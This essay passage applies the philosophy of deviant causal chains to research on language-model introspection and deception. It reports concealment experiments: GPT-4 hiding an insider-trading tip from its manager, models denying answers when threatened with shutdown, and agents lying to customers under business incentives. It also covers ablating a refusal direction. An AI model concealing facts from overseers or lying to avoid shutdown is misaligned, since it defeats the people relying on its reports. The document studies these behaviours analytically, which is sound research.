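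Lindsey's last criterion is that the model must represent the fact that it is in the state, not merely express the state. Suppose we ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it to say "love". The question might naturally lead it to begin "I am thinking about", and the stimulation would then supply the last word. This report is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model registered nothing about itself before producing the word. Grounding is a sensitivity condition like Peacocke's, and the example shows again that sensitivity is not enough. The last criterion therefore has to exclude much of the deviance that Davidson meant to exclude with the phrase "in the right way". Lindsey did not show directly that any model meets it.

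### Causal bypassing

Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett raised a more general worry in November 2025, which they called causal bypassing. To test whether a report depends on a state, researchers change the state and see whether the report changes. They hope that the intervention changes the state and that the state then changes the report. But the intervention may instead change the state and the report separately, and the report will be accurate in either case.

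Lindsey describes a study that shows how this could happen. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. The models may have detected their new taste for risk. But the training might also have separately made them more likely to call themselves risk-seeking, in which case they would have done so even if their choices had stayed cautious.

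If a report bypasses a state, the state plays no part in producing it. The state is then more like the cook's reason for adding sage when someone bumps her elbow than like the climber's wish, which did cause his hand to open.

The right comparison for an injection depends on what the model is supposed to be reporting. If it is reporting a thought about bread, the injection may bypass the thought by making the word "bread" more likely. If it is reporting that its activations have changed, nothing can bypass that state, because all the injection's effects run through the changed activations. The report could still be deviant if those activations produced it without the model detecting anything unusual.

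Morris and Plunkett thought the model's ability to name the concept was weak evidence, because a model with an added direction for bread tends to talk about bread anyway. They were more impressed that the model could tell it had received an injection. As Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a direction for bread has no direct connection to the idea of being injected. It was therefore hard to see how adding that direction could lead a model to report an injection, unless the model was detecting the change in its activations.

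### Saying "yes" without noticing anything

Injections might make models more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Small models do worse on this test. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested them with questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Stronger injections changed how strongly the models leaned towards "yes", but did not make them better at detecting injections.

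Commenters on Morris and Plunkett's argument suggested a subtler possibility. The injection might make the model inclined to mention bread, and saying "yes" to the question about injected thoughts gives it an opening to do so. Similarly, a man who longs to talk about his trip to Peru may say he has eaten something interesting lately, whether or not he has, so that someone will ask where.

Lindsey tested this by adding an instruction to talk about "a concept of your choice" if the model detected nothing. The model could now bring up bread after either answer, but Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. This is some evidence against the objection, though a modest drop could easily go undetected in 50 trials. Macar and colleagues used the same instruction with two open models, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. They also tried a prompt that rewarded detection but penalized the model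 for mentioning any concept. Both models still detected injections at moderate rates and gave no false alarms.

The best evidence against the objection comes from the models' wrong answers. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When Qwen claimed to detect an injection but named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" in 74.8% of cases. If Qwen had said "yes" so that it could then mention the injected concept, we would expect it to name that concept next.

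### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

The models in Lederman and Mahowald's study were much better at detecting an injection than at naming the injected concept. Depending on the layer, the detection rate ranged from 3.6% to 53.9% for Qwen and from 4.3% to 31.7% for Llama. The rate of correct naming did not exceed 13.9% for Qwen or 12.9% for Llama at any layer. These rates exclude incoherent answers, which strong injections often produce. Neither model gave a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 control runs and Llama had 50.

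Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", and both models' wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant and common words, whatever the injected concept was. Qwen's wrong guesses came after about 12 words, while its correct ones took about 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. This suggests that the continuing injection gradually pushed the model towards the right word.

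Two further experiments support this explanation. When the injection stopped at the end of the question, Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was at later layers. In the other experiment, putting the concept word into the conversation beforehand, as though the model had said it, raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4. The models may have been guessing from the text. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026) still cites the finding that models can detect a disturbance without reliably identifying its content.

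Whether a model notices an injection depends on the concept, even if noticing it isn't enough for the model to identify the concept. When Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts into Gemma, detection rates ranged from 0% for "monuments" to 97% for "trees".

Lederman and Mahowald also found that detection claims can be unreliable in ways that simple control questions miss. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, so they concentrated on layers where the two rates differed. But at one of these layers, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to detect a feeling of having hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than for the real question, so the models seem to have been responding to more than the style of the prompt. But they probably gave some of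 their correct answers because the prompt encouraged a "yes".

### The mechanism behind a detection

Macar and colleagues traced how an injection leads to an answer in Gemma. They found features in the later layers, which they call gates, that push the model towards answering "No". The gates are active when nothing has been injected. An injection activates many features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates so that the model can answer "yes". Some evidence carriers respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the injected concept is granite. Others respond to things like interjections.

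To test this, the researchers injected concepts but reset the most important gates to their ordinary values, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they injected nothing but set the gates to their suppressed values, the model claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. In a version where the researchers had already written the "yes" for the model, resetting the gates reduced correct naming much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. Naming therefore seems to use a largely separate route from detection, as Lederman and Mahowald's results also suggest.

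A simple leaning towards "yes" can't explain how the gates behave. If a single direction in the activations produced the answer, subtracting "bread" from "trees" and subtracting "trees" from "bread" should have opposite effects, and at most one should trigger a detection. But among pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well, both subtractions triggered a detection in 23.3% of pairs. This can happen because injections in opposite directions can both suppress the gates.

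*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives a general reason to doubt that models would learn to introspect. In the first stage of training, they predict text that others wrote, and reading their own activations seems to help little with that. Macar and colleagues' results fit this. After only this stage, Gemma reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were some. A similar open model, OLMo, distinguished the two cases only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Training can also hide the ability. When the researchers removed a direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

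Lindsey points out that models never encounter injections in training, so whatever detects them must have developed for another purpose. If training history sets the standard for a normal pathway, as it might for the carts, a true report of an injection is a by-product of a mechanism with a different function. The report still isn't an accident, because the same mechanism can produce such reports repeatedly.

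*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* used a task that makes lucky answers less likely. The researchers marked ten positions in a text and injected a concept at one of them or not at all. The model had to name the position or answer "none". Only the first word of its answer counted, so it could not base that answer on anything it had already written. Average accuracy on injected trials was 54% for a Qwen model, 44% for a LLaMA model and 66% for a Gemma model, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier runs. The LLaMA model also named a position in about 37% of trials with no injection.

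A bias towards answering "yes" could explain why a model names a position, but not why it names the correct one. The study traces the choice of position to one or two attention heads, components that copy information from one place in the text to another. A larger group of heads in earlier layers influences whether the model reports a position. The researchers patched in the earlier heads' activity from a run with an injection at one position, and the later heads' activity from a run with an injection at another. Qwen named the later heads' position in 38.0% of trials and the earlier heads' position in 2.9%.

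### Cues in the prompt

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that some apparent introspection depends only on the text the model receives. Li Ji-An and colleagues had shown a model sentences with labels they had calculated from its own activations, and it learned to predict the label of a new sentence. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict such labels just as well from the words alone. When they used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did barely better than it would have by always giving the most common label.

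The sentence determines the activations from which the researchers calculate the label, and the model can also predict the label from the sentence. The model's report can therefore bypass the activations and still be correct, just as someone who sees that a room is bright can correctly say that her pupils are small without checking them.

Lindsey's experiment avoids this problem, because the text is the same whether or not he injects a concept. But it has only two kinds of trial, so a model could succeed by noticing that something is odd, even if it couldn't tell an injection from anything else. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection in these trials. When the researchers also let them answer that someone had manipulated the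 prompt, Llama did little better than chance, while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened.

These results show that the models could not reliably identify where the oddity came from, but the models may still have been monitoring their own states, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Similarly, a ferry passenger can know that she feels sick without knowing whether the waves or the prawns caused it.

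Their more basic objection is that even perfect accuracy would not be enough. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the size of its activations passed a threshold. Its reports might be accurate, grounded and internal, but it would not be monitoring its states as such. Network 1 used much the same rule to stop its cart. The models in the position task did not use this rule, since random directions of the same size rarely led to correct answers. But a more complicated rule about which directions are unusual would raise the same question.

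*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* rejects the contrast between detecting anomalies and introspecting. It counts detecting an internal change as introspection if the report is grounded and internal and does not simply translate the change into words. For a strong kind of introspection, Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's other representations, but they note that some philosophers think people know their own minds in less demanding ways. On one such view, I find out whether I believe it will rain by considering whether it will rain, not by inspecting my beliefs. If so, even people's ordinary reports about themselves may come fairly directly from the states they describe. The lack of an inner monitor is therefore not enough to make a model's route deviant. We first need to say what the normal route is, the same question Keil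 asked about action.

A self-report can also be false when it seems to have been caused in the right way. In another of Lindsey's experiments, he filled in a model's answer to a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually said it was an accident. But if he had added the direction for "bread" to the activations before the word appeared, Opus 4.1 more often said that the word was intentional, and in one case it made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. Adding the direction after the word did not have this effect, so the model seems to have been relying on its earlier activations, where an intention to say "bread" would have left a trace.

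## The concealed trade: whether an advantage explains a model's false report

None of the false self-reports described so far benefited the model. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues tested a case in which one would. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 play an AI investment manager whose company needed better results. A colleague gave it an inside tip about a merger. GPT-4 traded on the tip and then hid the tip when reporting to its manager, although nothing in the prompt told it to lie. The manager could also ask whether GPT-4 had known about the merger beforehand, and answering "no" would be plainly false.

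There was a reason to deny the tip, since admitting it could cost the company its gains. But a reason to do something may not be why someone did it, as with Larry's wish for a cream soda. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) cites Davidson for this distinction and argues that research on deception in language models often overlooks it.

Shkolnikov imagines a system that announces its plans by flipping two coins. The first decides whether it says it "will" or "will not" trade on inside information, and the second whether it says it "will" or "will not" admit this. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. The coins don't respond to what the system could gain, even though this announcement looks deceitful, and they still wouldn't if they were loaded to produce it more often.

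The coins resemble the bump to the cook's elbow, because the advantage plays no part. For a case closer to the climber's, suppose a prompt warns that admitting the tip means losing the gains, and the warning's negative wording makes the model more likely to answer "no" to any question. The warning both describes a reason for the denial and causes it, but the model would have answered "no" even if the same negative wording had described a reason to confess.

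According to Shkolnikov, researchers can mistake a model's later report for an earlier commitment, or a sampled word for a preference. They can also wrongly assume that a model's preference for falsehood serves an advantage, or that a goal the model was given is its own.

### Commitments and preferences

Shkolnikov tested for these mistakes in two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, whose answer probabilities anyone can read. In a guessing game, Shkolnikov showed each model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". A model's internal state depends on the text so far, which was the same in every run, so no run could contain a secret choice that the others lacked. When Shkolnikov later asked which option the model had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, the model assigned 8 a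 probability of about 99.9%.

In another version, Shkolnikov chose an option by random sampling and added it to the conversation. The model's later answers followed that option about 99% of the time, and its explanations justified the option. If a model says it hid a tip to protect the gains, it may likewise be making up a reason for something already in the text.

A model may also give a false answer that it ranked second, because sampling sometimes picks a less likely word. GPT-4 answered the trading questions with a fairly random setting, so some of its denials may have arisen this way. Shkolnikov showed this effect with yes-or-no questions about an equipment log. The sampling rule, which discards very unlikely words, left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false, and false answers appeared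 even when the model gave the true one a higher probability.

But asking only which answer ranks first can hide an effect of the advantage. Suppose the prospect of keeping the gains raises the probability of "no" from 5% to 40%. The advantage has made a large difference, although the truth still ranks first. Shkolnikov's trading experiments therefore use a finer measure and compare it between conditions:

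*concealment share = P(concealing answer) / (P(concealing answer) + P(truthful answer))*

### Whether the falsehood has to pay

Even a real preference for a false answer may be unrelated to the advantage. Shkolnikov therefore proposes comparing a model that made the trade with one that did not.

| | Model favours admitting a trade | Model favours denying a trade |
|---|---|---|
| It traded | True | False, and protects the gains |
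| It did not trade | False, with nothing to gain | True |

If the model favours the false answer only when it traded, Shkolnikov counts this as evidence that the advantage contributes to its preference. The comparison rules out a model that is simply bad at telling the truth, but not one that denies everything, because that model's denials are also false only when a false answer is to its advantage.

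A better test keeps the facts the same and changes whether the denial protects the gains. Shkolnikov tried this too, in a reconstruction of the trading task. The model always receives the tip, so denying it is always false. In one version, the company's compliance department reverses the trade if the report names a non-public source. In the other, it reverses the trade if the report does not name one. A model that conceals the tip to keep the gains should conceal it in the first version and admit it in the second. But the models did not reliably answer check questions about how the rule affected the gains, so the experiment leaves open whether the gains explain the false report.

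What Amy already knew had a clearer effect. With no money at stake, the concealment share was higher in prompts where Amy knew only what was in the report than in prompts where she knew about the tip, by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. We would expect this if the models favoured "no" because it could mislead her.

These averages combine two kinds of question with very different results. When the concealing answer was "no", Amy's ignorance raised the share by 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen. When the concealing answer was "yes", it raised the share by only 8 points and 1 point. Suppose the sentence about Amy pushes the model both towards concealment and towards the word "no", and that these effects add up. For Gemma, the push towards concealment is then 33.5 points and the push towards "no" is 25.5, since their sum is 59 and their difference is 8. For Qwen, they are 13 and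 12. On this rough calculation, nearly half of the effect on the first kind of question came from the push towards "no" rather than towards concealment.

Even the remainder may not depend on what Amy could come to believe. The sentence stating that she knows about the tip also repeats that the model received it before the merger became public. This reminder could make the truthful answer more likely, regardless of who else knew about the tip. A follow-up by Shkolnikov with different wording did not establish that Amy's beliefs were what mattered.

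Shkolnikov also gave the trading system the goal of maximizing quarterly returns. On questions where answering "no" concealed the tip, this raised Gemma's concealment share by 12 points when concealment saved the gains, and by 3 points when it lost them. Qwen's share rose by 9 and 4 points respectively. The goal therefore pushed both models towards concealment even when it gave them a reason to admit the tip.

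This looks like a deviant chain. The goal of making returns led the model to conceal the tip when concealment served that goal, but it would have led to concealment even when disclosure served it better, perhaps because profit-hungry traders in the training text tend to hide things. However, the model failed the check questions, so it may have misunderstood the compliance rule and concealed the tip for the sake of returns, just as Sally deleted her paper by pressing a key she thought would save it.

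*Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these problems. The researchers turned off random sampling and had models play a guessing game in which they wrote down their secret object at every turn. At the end, the researchers copied the conversation several times and asked about a different object in each copy. A model that answered "no" every time had denied every object it could have chosen. With nothing at stake, no model did this. When the researchers told the models that a "yes" would lose the game, the rate of such denials was at most 1.3%. When they threatened to shut the model down for losing, the rate rose to 42% for Qwen-3-235B and 26.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed at zero for GPT-4o.

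So the two models gave false answers almost only when the stakes were high. But there was no version in which answering "no" led to the shutdown. If mentioning a shutdown simply made "no" more likely, the results could have been the same.

### Defining the intention behind a choice

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the intention with which an agent acts. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still want to start the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

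In simplified symbols, the main condition is:

*EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed as π would make it)*

Here EU is expected utility (how good the result is for the agent on average), π is what the agent does, π′ is an alternative, and Y is a set of outcomes. The agent intended the outcomes in Y if the condition holds for Y but not for any smaller set of those outcomes. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intended each outcome.

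Suppose keeping the gains is worth 10 to the trading model and an honest report is worth 2. Naming a non-public source reverses the trade, so denying the tip is worth 10 and admitting it is worth 2. If the gains were safe either way, admitting the tip would be worth 12. Since that is at least as much as the 10 from denying it, the model intended to keep the gains.

The model did not intend to mislead Amy. If she were certain to be misled even after an honest report, that report would still reverse the trade and be worth only 2. Her false belief is a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car. Shkolnikov defines deceit as requiring an intent to mislead, so under this rule even a model that lied for the gains would not be deceiving her. If Amy herself decided whether to reverse the trade, misleading her would be a means to keeping the gains, and the model would have intended it.

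We can't usually look up what an outcome is worth to a language model, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. An agent intended an outcome if it would have behaved differently had that outcome been guaranteed. They prove that the two definitions agree for any agent that would choose the best option however its situation changed, and would change its behaviour only when it gained by doing so. In one demonstration, they told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It dropped hints about a yellow fruit, but stopped if the user had already said the word. To apply this test to the trade, we could tell the model that the gains are safe whatever it reports, and see whether it then admits the tip.

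A deviant causal chain can pass this test. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. They say that he did not intend this because he did not know who the pedestrian was. That is true, but it leaves out his nervousness. Suppose Louis does recognize his uncle, and the thought of finally killing him makes him lose control. He still doesn't run his uncle over intentionally. But if he had known that his uncle was about to die anyway, he might have stayed calm and kept control. In that case, guaranteeing the outcome would have changed his behaviour, so the behavioural definition counts the death as intended. The definition may also give the wrong result for the climber, for the same reason.

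Ward and colleagues could reply that nervousness would not lead to the best option under every change to the situation. If Louis had needed to steer left to hit his uncle, his nervousness would not have made him steer left. This is a good reply, but it excludes deviance by requiring a very demanding kind of sensitivity. Ward and colleagues say that GPT-4 arguably meets this requirement approximately, and admit that it is unclear how far language models in general do. They also set out to define the intention behind a decision, not to say which movements are intentional actions. When they apply the definition to a language model, they treat its replies as decisions, so nothing it writes can count as the equivalent of a trembling hand.

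Guaranteeing an outcome can also have other effects. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the mention of C-4 may have revealed what the instructions were for, or made avoiding harm weigh more than being helpful. Similarly, telling the trading model that its gains are safe might remove a warning whose wording had made the model more likely to answer "no". To test this, we would need to compare that statement with an equally reassuring one that leaves the gains at risk. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) uses controls of this kind to test whether an action changes with the fact that should decide it but not with irrelevant cues. Jia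 notes that passing such tests does not identify the mechanism inside the model.

### Goals that come from someone else

Even if a model conceals a tip to keep the gains, the prompt may have given it that goal, and perhaps told it to conceal the tip too. Shkolnikov compared two prompts. Both gave the model the compliance rule and the goal of keeping the gains, but one also told it to credit the trade to public analysis. The added instruction raised the concealment share by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, so telling the models to conceal had a clear effect beyond giving them a reason to.

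*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a similar gap in simulated customer service. The researchers checked that a model knew what a customer was owed, such as a refund, and then gave the model a business incentive to deny it. Under the incentive, eighteen models made false claims in about a quarter of scored conversations on average, compared with 69% when the prompt told them to lie. Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9–16% of conversations under the incentive and 86–88% when told to. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half under the incentive alone, while GPT-5.5 did not lie in either condition.

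Shkolnikov defines agency as behaviour driven by the system's own objective, and says this parallels Davidson's distinction. Since prompts and training could explain the lies in these experiments, Shkolnikov concludes that no experiment among them shows that a model has a deceptive objective of its own.

This asks for more than Davidson did, since his distinction does not depend on where a reason came from. *Giving Practical Reasons* points out that you can give someone a reason to read your draft just by asking. If she reads it because you asked, your request is her reason. Likewise, a human trader who hides a tip to meet his firm's target acts for that reason, although the firm set the target. A prompt may cause a model's behaviour by giving the model a goal, so showing that the prompt caused the behaviour does not rule out a goal.

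Shkolnikov allows that even a Venus flytrap can have biological objectives. Evolution gave the flytrap those objectives, and training might give a model objectives in a similar way. If Shkolnikov is right about the flytrap, an outside origin should not by itself rule out a model's having objectives.

A stronger argument is that the prompt gives the goal to a character rather than to the model. An actor who plays a thief doesn't take the jewels in order to be rich. To separate the character's goal from the model's own, Shkolnikov told the models that the trader was fictional and that they would receive their own score, which sometimes rewarded the opposite report. The models' own score had the larger effect, at about 6 points against 1 in Gemma and 11 against 3 in Qwen, but the character's gains seemed to have some effect too. The test was exploratory, and its stakes were hard to compare.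 The result fits Goldstein and Levinstein's worry that training, prompts and user instructions may leave a model with a mix of competing tendencies instead of one coherent set of desires. That would make it harder to say which goal explains a lie, wherever the goals came from.

The origin of a goal may matter more for blame than for whether someone acts for a reason. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes Harry Frankfurt's view that if someone wholeheartedly wants to do what he does, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Mele disagrees. He imagines that manipulators give an exceptionally kind woman a ruthless killer's values overnight, and he thinks she is not responsible for what she then does. But his example assumes that she acts on her new values, so she can act for a reason without being to blame for what she does.

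Buckareff's argument that manipulation prevents intentional action covers only direct interventions in the brain, not an upbringing that shapes how someone reasons. Adding a direction to a model's activations resembles a direct intervention. A prompt seems more like a request, because the model processes it the way it processes any other text.

The source of a goal also matters for preventing the behaviour. If a model hides trades only when its prompt mentions returns, its user can change the prompt. A goal that came from training might survive that change, and the model might hide the goal during testing.
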